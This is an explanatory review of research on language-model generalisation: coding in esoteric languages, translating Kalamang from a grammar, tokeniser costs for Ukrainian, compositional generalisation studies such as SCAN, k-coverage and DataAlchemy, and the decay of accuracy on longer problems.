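GPT-5.4 did best at first on Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, even though Befunge-98 has fewer repositories. *EsoLang-Bench* also argues that the type of error depends on how scarce a language is. Models wrote valid but wrong programs in the better-covered languages and programs that would not run in the scarcer ones. This pattern holds only because the paper groups Befunge-98 with the better-covered languages and Whitespace with the scarcer ones, which contradicts its own repository counts. With so few languages, a better measure of coverage might change the conclusion, but repository counts do not support the argument.

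The low scores might instead reflect how awkward esoteric languages are to use. *EsoLang-Bench* argues that difficulty alone can't explain scores of a few per cent, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and found new mathematical results. However, a model that is good at olympiad mathematics may still be unable to keep track of dozens of unnamed memory cells. The paper also points out that models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. This fits either explanation, because Rust is better represented in training data than any esoteric language and was also designed for practical use.

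The generator results also leave open whether models struggle with Brainfuck because it is awkward or because they have seen so little of it. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with a Python generator, up from 29 without one. The generator may have helped by taking over the bookkeeping that makes Brainfuck awkward. But although Brainfuck is as scarce as before, the generator also makes the task more familiar, because the model can do most of its work in Python.

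One of the researchers behind *EsoLang-Bench* wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the interpreter and the documentation from the prompts. This shows that a person can learn the languages from that material, but the researcher, like the agents, could test and revise programs. Nobody has measured how well programmers can write Brainfuck without running it.

*EsoLang-Bench* describes an experiment that could separate the two explanations. Researchers would invent a small programming language and train copies of one model on different numbers of programs written in it. The language would be equally awkward for every copy, so any difference in their accuracy would be due to coverage. Repeating the experiment with a second invented language as awkward as Brainfuck would show how much awkwardness matters when coverage is the same.

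A simpler version of this experiment needs no training. Researchers could invent two programming languages, one convenient and one awkward, and test existing models on both. If models did nearly as well in the convenient language as in Python, unfamiliarity alone would not be much of an obstacle. Sharma and colleagues also suggest building a new language, mainly to rule out earlier exposure.

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

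A programming language has a complete definition, and an interpreter shows at once whether a program works. But grammars of human languages leave out a great deal, and usually only a speaker can tell whether a sentence is right.

In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a language from a book. They chose Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua that linguists documented only recently. It has a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 3,000 translated sentences, but almost no other text that a model could have trained on. Their results suggested that a model could translate between Kalamang and English with the grammar in its prompt. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, so the method seemed to offer a way to translate many languages that hardly appear on the web.

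A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which of the two helped. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which can take in the whole book at once, and had it translate 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

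| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations from the book | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The whole book and 400 more translated sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Explanations make up more than 80% of the book, but leaving them out made no difference to translation into English. With only the explanations, models translated better than with nothing, but no better than with a word list. Part of the explanations' benefit may come from the Kalamang words they contain.

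The results for translation into Kalamang are less clear, since the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples and word pairs. Most of this gap disappeared when the examples came with glosses, which explain each sentence word by word. That prompt scored 33.7, which was 0.7 points below the whole book and not a significant difference. A prompt with just a few example sentences scored higher still, at 38.9, and used about 800 tokens, while the whole book takes up nearly 100,000.

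One sentence from the book contains the words "bal se sor=at na", which mean roughly "dog already fish eat". The accompanying gloss identifies "=at" as the object marker. From this one example, a reader learns four words, the object marker and that the verb can follow the object. An explanation might state the same rule in general terms, but the model would still have to find it, understand the linguist's terminology and apply it to new words.

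The researchers found similar results for Nepali and Guarani, which are better documented than Kalamang and which the model had probably seen in training. In these languages, the model scored up to 4 points higher with the examples alone than with the whole book. The researchers also trained a much smaller translation model on the Kalamang examples. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book, which suggests that most of what Gemini used from the book was in the examples.

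Grammatical information did help in tasks about grammar. The researchers had the model choose between real Kalamang sentences and versions with the words in a different order. A prompt that listed the language's grammatical features worked up to 8% better than the whole grammar book, so the form of the information matters as well as its content. Linguists wrote the book for other linguists, so it is not a good test of whether a model could learn from a textbook written for beginners.

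Aycock and colleagues also criticised the original test because it had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and its scoring ignored word order. The person who provided the human comparison may also have learned from the test sentences while taking the test. Their own study was limited to an automatic score because they could not find enough proficient speakers to judge the translations. It also used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, and later models may get more out of explanations.

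A description of the rules was not enough for models to use an unfamiliar language well, whether it was a programming language or a human one. The models in *EsoLang-Bench* had full documentation and still failed, and written advice did not help the weaker agents. The strongest agents overcame this by running programs and correcting their mistakes, but a model translating into Kalamang has no similar way to check a sentence.

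### Puzzles in disguised languages

Linguistics olympiads avoid the problem of incomplete grammars. In their Rosetta Stone puzzles, contestants see sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, work out the rules and translate new sentences. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) explains that the examples contain everything the solver needs, so the puzzles test reasoning about a language without requiring any knowledge of it.

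This doesn't work if the model already knows the language. Most puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad use languages with very few speakers or none, but some use well-covered ones such as Italian. A model that knows Italian can ignore the examples. Khouja and colleagues dealt with this in LingOly-TOO, a set of olympiad puzzles in which experts have disguised the languages. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the method as rearranging elements of the language so that it looks new but the puzzle has the same solution.

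In a made-up puzzle, the solver learns that in Italian "gatto" means "cat", "gatti" means "cats" and "libro" means "book", and has to find the word for "books", which is "libri". Replacing every letter except "a" with another one, always in the same way, turns "gatto" into "pakku", "gatti" into "pakke" and "libro" into "redlu". The rule is still to change the last vowel, so a model can work out the answer, "redle", from the examples even though it can no longer recall it from memory.

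If a model does worse on the disguised version, it was probably relying on what it knew about the language. Changing the numbers in a school mathematics problem follows the same logic. But people may also find a disguised language harder, because they can no longer recognise words that resemble those in their own language. *Think Fast* assumes that every disguised version takes a person as long as the original, which is reasonable for a language no contestant knows but less so for Italian.

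*Load-Bearing Context* offers another way to check where an answer comes from. It removes individual examples from a puzzle and records which questions can no longer be answered from the rest. If a model still gives the right answer to one of those questions, it has either guessed or used knowledge from outside the puzzle.

### What tokenisers add to the cost

Languages that are scarce in training data often have a further disadvantage in how their text is split into tokens. A common way to build a tokeniser is to start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages end up in several pieces.

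*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how many tokens seven models needed per word of Ukrainian court decisions. All seven needed more than two, even though Ukrainian is far better covered in training data than Kalamang.

| Model | Tokens per word | Accuracy in naming the outcome of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.43 | 91.2% |
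| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.65 | 89.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.06 | 91.6% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 3.08 | 96.0% |
| Nova Pro | 3.61 | 92.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.89 | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.90 | 86.8% |

A 1,000-word decision in Ukrainian takes about 2,430 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick and 3,900 with Qwen3 32B. Companies usually charge by the token, so at the same price per token, the same text costs 60% more to process with Qwen3. If both models could take in 128,000 tokens at once, about 52,600 words of Ukrainian would fit in Llama 4 Maverick and about 32,800 in Qwen3. The differences between languages can be much larger. Ovcharov cites work by Petrov and colleagues, who found that languages in non-Latin scripts can need 2 to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content.

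It is less clear that splitting words more finely makes models less accurate. In the table, accuracy is almost unrelated to how finely a model splits words. The two Qwen3 models use practically the same tokeniser but differ in accuracy by seven percentage points, and the larger one has the second-highest score despite splitting words almost as finely as any other model. The seven models also differ in size, design and training data, which could easily hide a small effect of the tokeniser.

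There are also reasons to be cautious about the accuracy scores. The court granted the claim in 84% of the cases, so a model that always gave that answer would score almost as high as Qwen3 32B. Ovcharov used Nemotron Super 3 to settle disagreements about the correct label in 68 of the 273 cases, which may have favoured that model when he tested it.

Ovcharov cites a 2021 study by Rust and colleagues, in which multilingual models did better in languages that made up more of their training data. The number of tokens per word was a useful indicator of that share, so a language with many tokens per word usually has little training data too. To isolate the tokeniser's effect on accuracy, researchers would have to train two models on the same text with different tokenisers.

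### How far other languages lag behind English

Some of the evidence for a gap between languages is several years old. Ovcharov cites 2023 studies in which multilingual models did worse in Ukrainian than in English and ChatGPT's accuracy varied considerably between languages. His own 2026 results show that current models can do well on an easy task in Ukrainian. Without any examples, all seven models he tested identified the type of case correctly in at least 94.5% of decisions, and the best two reached 98.9%.

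These scores do not measure a gap between Ukrainian and English, because the test has no English version. The task is also easy, since a case's wording and the laws it cites often indicate which of the four types it is. A model could classify cases well and still make mistakes when it has to explain the decision or write in Ukrainian.

A fair comparison needs the same questions in both languages, with translations that speakers have checked. Otherwise a low score may only reflect a bad translation. The questions should also not depend on local knowledge, because a model that can't name a particular Ukrainian court in Ukrainian may not be able to name it in English either.

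Adding examples to the prompt does not reliably close a gap either. When Ovcharov added three solved examples in Ukrainian, Qwen3 235B's score for naming the outcome of a case fell from 93.8% to 67.8%, while Qwen3 32B's rose from 86.8% to 89.7%. He attributes the losses to the Ukrainian examples themselves. Any general explanation is uncertain, because the examples had opposite effects on two models from the same family.

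Models may also be able to work through a language they know better, much as the agents wrote Brainfuck through Python. A model could translate a question into English, solve it there and translate the answer back. If mistakes at each step are independent and any mistake spoils the answer, the accuracy is

$$a = t_1 \times s \times t_2$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the chances of translating the question and the answer correctly, and s is the accuracy in English. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems directly in some language and 90% in English. If each translation is right 95% of the time, the detour gives 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%, which is better than answering directly. If each translation is right only 80% of the time, the result is about 58%, which is worse.

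Working in a familiar language and then translating works so well for Brainfuck because an agent can test its generator until the translation is exact. For a human language, this works only if the model can already translate well, so it is most useful for languages with a moderate amount of training data. It would help very little with Kalamang, which the model cannot translate.

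## Can models combine parts they have learned in ways they have not seen?

No training set can contain every combination of the things a model learns. A user can form a billion sequences of three from 1,000 instructions, and nearly all of them will be missing from the training data, even if each instruction occurs there thousands of times. Compositional generalisation means handling the missing combinations by using what the model learned about the parts. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) defines it more exactly as giving the right results for the remaining combinations after seeing every part and the right results for some combinations.

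### The systematicity argument

The question is older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain human thought. They held that human abilities always come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

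Systematicity is easy to explain if the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, much as a language builds sentences out of words. A process that can build "John loves the girl" from its parts can also build "the girl loves John". A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to each other along weighted connections. This design does not guarantee that a network able to represent one of these thoughts can represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thoughts, though a network of neurons might implement a system of symbols.

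*Systematicity redux* describes the argument as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing symbols isn't an alternative to the symbol theory. The first half of the dilemma applies to language models. If their design doesn't guarantee systematicity, it has to come from training. The second half matters more to philosophers of mind than to users of language models, who only need the model to combine parts reliably.

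### Commands with a word left out

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested this with SCAN, a set of simple commands paired with actions. "Jump" stands for JUMP, and "walk twice" for WALK WALK. They trained recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were then a common choice for machine translation. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the networks were almost perfect.

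In a harder version, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in many longer commands. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". According to *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), the best standard recurrent network had reached 12.5% on this test. A convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together, had reached 69.2%. The failures followed no obvious rule. One recurrent network carried out "jump and run opposite right" correctly but failed on "jump and run".

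The 12.5% probably makes the networks look worse than they were. "Jump" only appeared alone in training, so a network that treated it as a word that always stands alone had learned a real pattern in its data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also objected that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula, Baroni and Lake used a fairer test, leaving out from training only commands that contained "around right" and keeping others that contained "around left" or "right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks generalised considerably more in this test, but that Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules of composition.

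Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, had more success by changing the training. They trained a network on a stream of small composition tasks in which the meaning of an invented word could change from one task to the next. Memorising meanings therefore didn't help, and the network had to work them out from a few examples. They report that the network became about as systematic as people.

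This shows that neural networks can be systematic, which many readers of Fodor and Pylyshyn had doubted. But it doesn't show that their design makes them systematic, because the same network could have learned something much narrower from other data. The important question is therefore which training examples are enough to make a network systematic.

### Which combinations the data support

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) give an exact answer for one way of generalising, which is to replace part of an input with something that has behaved the same way before. They call their measure k-coverage.

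Suppose every input consists of three tokens. The first two determine a hidden value, and this value and the third token determine the output. The learner never sees the hidden value and has only these six examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A B E | P |
| C D E | P |
| A B F | Q |
| C D F | Q |
| A B G | R |
| U V H | S |

What is the output for C D G, which is not in the table? Coverage gives the answer in three steps.

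1. **Functional equivalence.** A B and C D both occur before E, with the same output, and both occur before F, again with the same output. They share two contexts and agree in both, so they are functionally equivalent for k = 2. They are not equivalent for k = 3, which requires three shared contexts. If they had disagreed in even one shared context, they would not be equivalent for any k.
2. **The substitution graph.** Draw a point for every possible input, including those missing from the training data. Connect two points whenever the inputs differ only by equivalent fragments. C D G is then connected to A B G.
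3. **Coverage.** The k-coverage of the training data contains every input that a chain of such connections links to a training example. C D G is linked to A B G, whose output is R, so the answer is R.

A chain can have more than one step. If further examples showed that M N is equivalent to C D, then M N G would be covered too, because it would be linked to C D G, which nobody has observed, and through C D G to A B G.

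C D H is outside the coverage, even though C D and H both occur in the training data, because the only example with H is U V H, and U V shares no context with C D. The two fragments may well produce the same hidden value, but nothing in the training data shows that they do. Coverage therefore depends only on the training data.

### One supporting context is not enough

Chang and colleagues tested how well k-coverage predicts what a model learns. They used 50 tokens and two random functions, one for the hidden value and one for the output. They trained models from scratch using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 61,000 inputs could be formed from the parts that appeared in training.

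With 5,000 training examples, all the new combinations in the test were already covered for k = 1, so a learner that needed only one shared context would have got every one right. Real models needed about 20,000 examples, a third of all possible inputs, to become nearly perfect. With 10,000 examples, they were more accurate on inputs that were still covered at larger values of k, and they improved slowly on inputs with little support, even over 50,000 passes through the data.

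Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing. Those test inputs used a value of one of the random functions that never occurred in training and could not be inferred from the rest of the data, so a model could only guess. The rise in accuracy inside the coverage is more informative, because there the answers can be worked out and the number of supporting contexts predicts which ones the model will get right.

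Chang and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why models struggle with rare cases (the "long tail"). A rare combination in real text may count as in-distribution, but if its parts appear in few of the same contexts as anything else, a model has little evidence for how to handle it.

### How much data full coverage takes

Chang and colleagues also proved how many examples a learner needs if it generalises exactly within the k-coverage. With n tokens, it can handle all new combinations of familiar parts once the number of training examples reaches about

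$$N \approx n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}$$

ignoring factors that grow only with the logarithm of n. For k of 2 or more, they also proved that there are tasks on which fewer examples are not enough.

A rough count explains the exponent. There are $n^2$ two-token fragments and n hidden values, so about n fragments lead to each value. If N examples are spread evenly over the $n^3$ possible inputs, each input is in the training data with probability $p = N/n^3$. The probability that two fragments both occur with a given third token is $p^2$, so on average they share $np^2$ contexts. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly $(np^2)^k$. Each fragment has about n possible partners and needs to share k contexts with at least one of them, so $n(np^2)^k$ must be about 1 or more. Solving for p and multiplying by $n^3$ gives the formula.

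The predicted exponent is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2 and about 2.33 for k = 3. The measured exponent was 2.26, which is consistent with the models needing about two shared contexts. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplied the data required by about 4.8, while the number of possible inputs grew eightfold. The exponent hardly changed as model size increased from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It was also within the predicted range for Mamba, a different network design.

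Models needed less data when they learned to write out intermediate results. With three functions in a row, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76 when models learned to write the hidden values as well as the final output. With this kind of chain of thought, tasks with two, three and five functions had almost the same exponent, because each step became a separate small problem.

### When one input matters twice

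Substitution works much less well if a token affects the output in two ways. Suppose the price of sending a parcel depends on its total weight, which depends on the item and the quantity. Two orders with the same weight then cost the same to send. But if there is also a handling fee for each item, you can no longer work out the price of one order from the price of the other.

Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. In their version, the second token helps determine the hidden value and also affects the output directly, so the pairs A B and C D are interchangeable only if B and D are the same token. The models failed to generalise fully even after training on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible inputs, and increasing their size to 1.5 billion parameters helped little. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate representation of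 each hidden value for each second token. Writing out the hidden value helped but did not fully solve the problem.

Part of the difficulty comes from the data. With 50 tokens, about 50 fragments lead to each hidden value, but on average only about one of them has any given second token, so there is very little to substitute. Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may explain why language models struggle with complex planning, where one early choice can affect the outcome in several ways, but they did not test this on planning problems.

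### Rules that reach beyond coverage

Natural tasks have regularities that random functions lack, and a model can use them to generalize beyond its coverage. Chang and colleagues name two kinds. A function may have a general property, such as giving the same result when its inputs are swapped. The same function may also appear at several points in a task, so what a model learns at one point helps at another.

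In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained small transformers (the network design behind most language models) to add numbers given either directly or through variables, as in "a is 3, b is 5, what is a + b?" The sums start again from zero after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. The models could handle combinations of variables and numbers that were missing from training. The same internal component did the addition whether the numbers were given directly or through variables.

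*Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) found that models learn some general properties and not others. Networks were trained to predict the state of a simulated world after several actions, without being shown the states in between. Some actions undo others, so if a step right leads from X to Y, a step left leads from Y to X. When training included only one of the two steps, transformers predicted the other correctly at least 93% of the time. But they failed to learn that repeating an action three, four or five times returned the world to its starting state, even when the training sequences were long enough to show it.

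The steps that a model could infer also took much longer to learn. The transformers had learned all the steps in their training data after 1,200 updates, but got half of the unseen ones right only after 16,000. An experimenter who had stopped at 1,200 updates would have reported that the models failed to generalise.

### New sequences that do something old

A new sequence of operations can have the same overall effect as one a model has already learned. For example, sorting the letters of "hotel" and then keeping only the vowels gives "eo", and so does keeping only the vowels and then sorting them. A model that has learned one sequence can therefore answer questions about the other without having learned what either operation does.

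In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence. They trained small transformers on sequences of up to six operations and tested them on new sequences. They trained some models only on final answers and others on the result of each step as well.

In one set of tasks, each of six operations replaced letters according to its own random table, and no two sequences of operations had the same effect. Models trained only on final answers scored exactly 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six. Adding an operation that does nothing made accuracy nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, because a new sequence often differed from a training sequence only in where that operation came.

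Unlike the values outside coverage in Chang and colleagues' study, these answers could in principle be worked out from the training data. Suppose "a then b" is missing, but "a then c", "d then c" and "d then b" are present. To find the missing result, you can apply "a then c", reverse "d then c" and then apply "d then b". The effects of c and d cancel, leaving "a then b". With two operations per sequence, training included 24 of the 30 possible sequences. But a network could instead memorise 24 tables of 26 letters each, which takes only 624 entries, and nothing in the training rewarded it for finding the operations behind them.

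The second set of tasks used ordinary operations on text, such as sorting letters, keeping the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. Many sequences of these operations are equivalent, some only for certain inputs. As the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training rose from none to all, the accuracy of models trained only on final answers rose from near zero to about 80%.

The near-zero score depends on a loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same output on at least 1% of inputs, and also tried higher thresholds.

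| Agreement needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no equivalents in training | Accuracy with equivalents for every test sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The models could have scored 84% on sequences without equivalents without composing functions in new ways. At the 95% threshold, such a sequence may still agree with a training sequence on up to 95% of inputs, so a model that treated it as the training sequence could score that high. This explanation also fits the results from the 25% threshold upwards, where accuracy without equivalents was always below the threshold. The 4% accuracy at the 1% threshold is slightly too high for it, but other runs with the same threshold gave about 1% or less. The results therefore support Pruthi and colleagues' view that the models mostly reused familiar overall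 functions.

### What seeing each step changes

Models trained on the result of every step were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, including those built from random letter tables. Intermediate results show what each operation does, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the operations' combined effect. Beyond the training length, these models did well only at lengths close to it. Models trained on ordinary arithmetic have the same problem.

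They also needed good module coverage, which means that each operation appears in training in the same positions, and next to the same neighbours, as in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measured the mismatch in position by

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_i P_{\text{test}}(i,j)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{test}}(i,j)}{P_{\text{train}}(i,j)}$$

Here k is the length of the sequence, not the number of supporting contexts, and P(i, j) is the share of sequences with operation i in position j. The measure is zero if these shares are the same in the training and test sets. Suppose each of six operations comes first in a sixth of the test sequences, but one of them comes first in only 1 in 60 training sequences and the other five split the rest equally. The first position then adds about 0.25 to the sum. If that operation never came first in training, the measure would be infinite.

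As this mismatch grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model. A model that can sort letters as a second step may still fail to sort them as a first step. Part of the fall occurred because the more uneven training sets also contained fewer different sequences, a side effect of the method. When the researchers controlled for this, the mismatch still reduced accuracy.

On the ordinary text operations, equivalent sequences sometimes led these models to write wrong intermediate results followed by the right final answer. A test that checks only final answers would count these responses as successful reasoning.

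Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect of equivalence in a larger model, Llama 3 8B. They asked it to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks that often contains several programs solving the same problem in different ways. They chose nine problems with six programs each and gave the model extra training. When the training included four of a problem's programs, accuracy on the other two usually rose substantially, but when it included none, accuracy rose very little overall. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern.

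The result shows that Llama 3 predicts a new program's outputs better when the program's function is familiar, but not that it can predict them only then. The result covers only nine problems, and programs for the same problem may also share code, which could contribute to the improvement. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only reason for it.

### Two operations and a missing pair

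Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about models that write out their steps. Their test system, DataAlchemy, trains models from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. Each task applies two operations, and the model writes the result of the first before giving the answer.

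The models scored 100% on combinations in the training data but 0.01% on new combinations of the same operations. The table shows whether they got the intermediate result and the final answer right. "Alphabet" stands for the first operation and "position" for the second.

| Combinations in training | New combination | Intermediate result | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except position–position | Position–position | 100% | 0.01% |
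| All except alphabet–alphabet | Alphabet–alphabet | 100% | 0.01% |
| Alphabet–position only | Position–alphabet | 0% | 100% |
| Position–alphabet only | Alphabet–position | 0% | 100% |

When position–position was missing from training, the models did the first step correctly but got the second wrong. In training, a position step at the start had always been followed by an alphabet step, so the models had seen nothing to contradict the rule "after a position step, do an alphabet step". Zhao and colleagues found that the models copied the most similar sequence from training.

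Even the 0.01% fits this explanation. Both operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%. ANAN, for example, becomes NANA either way. A model that always did the wrong second step would get only these strings right.

The models trained on a single combination got every final answer right because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. They seem to have carried out the sequence they knew and ignored the labels. In the same kind of test with operations whose order matters, models scored 0% on both the intermediate result and the final answer. But with only one combination in training, the labels never changed, so nothing required the models to learn what they meant.

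Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on operations that never appeared in training, and the models scored 0%. This score isn't evidence about their reasoning, because nobody could apply an operation whose label they had never seen explained.

The failures on new combinations seem to contradict the results of Pruthi and colleagues, whose models also wrote out their steps but were nearly perfect. The most likely reason for the difference is that Pruthi and colleagues used more varied training data. Their models were trained on at least 24 combinations of six operations, while DataAlchemy's were trained on at most three combinations of two. With more combinations, a special rule for each pair becomes harder to learn than one rule for each operation. The studies also differ in other ways, so confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the number of operations.

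#### Recovery after a few examples

Zhao and colleagues also found that the failures were easy to repair with additional training. The models quickly learned a new combination even when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples contained it. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their view that models depend on similar patterns in the training data. But so few examples can't include every string, so the models must have applied what they learned to many strings that weren't in the examples. The original failures therefore look more like the result of missing examples than of a general inability to combine operations.

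Large models already trained on ordinary text did not do much better in DataAlchemy. After more training on some combinations, Llama 3 8B scored 8.52% on new ones and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%, though both scored 100% on the ones they had seen. Their earlier training had not taught them what the operation labels meant, so they too had to learn this from very few combinations.

### An upper bound cannot prove failure

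Zhao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem about how a model's error depends on the distance between its training data and the data in use:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error in use, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on n training examples, and B is the largest possible error on one example. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of examples. Δ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no examples. The inequality is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

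The theorem gives an upper limit on error. The model must do well if the right-hand side is small, but if it is large, the model may do badly or make no mistakes, so the theorem can't show that reasoning fails outside the training distribution.

The limit is uninformative once Δ reaches one half, because 2BΔ is then at least B, and no error can exceed B. In the tests on new combinations, none of the test prompts could occur in training, so Δ is 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most 2B, which is true of every model, including one that combines operations perfectly. The factor of 2 is unnecessary for errors between 0 and B, but even without it, the limit is uninformative when Δ is 1.

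The proof also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to relate the error on the training examples to the expected error. The inequality limits how far an average over independent examples is likely to be from its expected value. This works if the model is chosen before the examples are drawn. Here the model was fitted to those examples, so its average error on them can be far below its expected error.

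Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of 10,000 people and has to give the birthdays of new people from the same population. It would be wrong about nearly all of them. But its training error and Δ are both 0, so with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.2% on its error.

Measuring the error on fresh examples would repair the proof. So would allowing for every model that training could have produced, but this makes the limit much weaker, because ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ), where M is the number of such models. The smallest model in the study has 62,000 parameters. If each parameter is stored in 16 bits, the last term falls below B only with more than about 340,000 examples.

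A second theorem in the paper's appendix does predict that the chance of success falls as a task becomes less familiar, but it assumes that each new element multiplies this chance by a number below one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence for Zhao and colleagues' view therefore comes from their experiments, not the mathematics.

### From a few functions to the whole web

The small models in these studies were trained only on their task. Web text contains many recipes, proofs and programs in which familiar steps occur in different orders, so a model trained on it has had many more chances to learn that a step usually works the same way wherever it appears. Lake and Baroni's 2023 result suggests that varied practice of this kind can make a network much more systematic. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 0.01% from DataAlchemy to language models in general.

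The effect of supporting contexts is more likely to carry over to large models trained on natural text. Chang and colleagues found it in two network designs and across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and could predict which inputs a model would learn easily. If the effect holds for natural text, large models should combine common parts well and make more mistakes with parts that have appeared in few contexts, even when the parts are simple. But k-coverage applies to inputs of fixed length with one right answer. Nobody has calculated it for web text, where it is often unclear which phrases are interchangeable.

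Strong models can combine some familiar skills in unfamiliar ways. GPT-5.4 solved the Whitespace problems by combining a reference guide with its knowledge of Python, though it could also run its programs and correct them. Researchers could usefully test this ability without tools by explaining DataAlchemy's two operations to a large model in plain English and asking it to apply them in a new order. This would test what the model had already learned about following one step with another, which further training on three combinations would not do.

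## Why does accuracy fall on problems longer than those seen in training?

Language models are often bad at length generalisation, which means solving problems with more steps or larger inputs than any in training. Multiplying two 12-digit numbers, for example, takes the same kinds of steps as multiplying two 6-digit numbers, but more of them. Pruthi and colleagues' small models were nearly perfect on new sequences of lengths seen in training, but were accurate on longer sequences only slightly beyond the training length.

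Accuracy can fall for at least three reasons:

- Small errors accumulate. A model that is slightly unreliable at every step is more likely to slip somewhere in a long problem.
- The model meets positions or sizes that it never trained on. If no training input had more than 20 tokens, the network has had no practice at using the 35th.
- The model has learned a procedure that works at the training lengths but goes wrong when it has to run for longer.

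A person working by hand would also accumulate errors on longer problems, so we can learn little about the training data from such errors. Positions the model wasn't trained on and faulty procedures, however, are gaps in what it learned.

### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and one mistake makes the final answer wrong. It then solves a problem of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

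| Steps | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out how long a problem can be if the model is to succeed with probability s:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors at each step are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step problem without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance on a 693-step problem, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the longest manageable problem ten times longer.

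The formula gives a baseline for measured results. Doubling the number of steps should square the accuracy, so a model that solves 80% of 20-step problems should solve 64% of 40-step problems and 41% of 80-step problems. If it does much worse, it is making more errors per step on longer problems. That could be a failure to generalise, or the individual steps could be harder in long problems. A model can beat the baseline if it corrects its own mistakes, or if the test mixes easy and hard problems, because the easy ones keep the average up.

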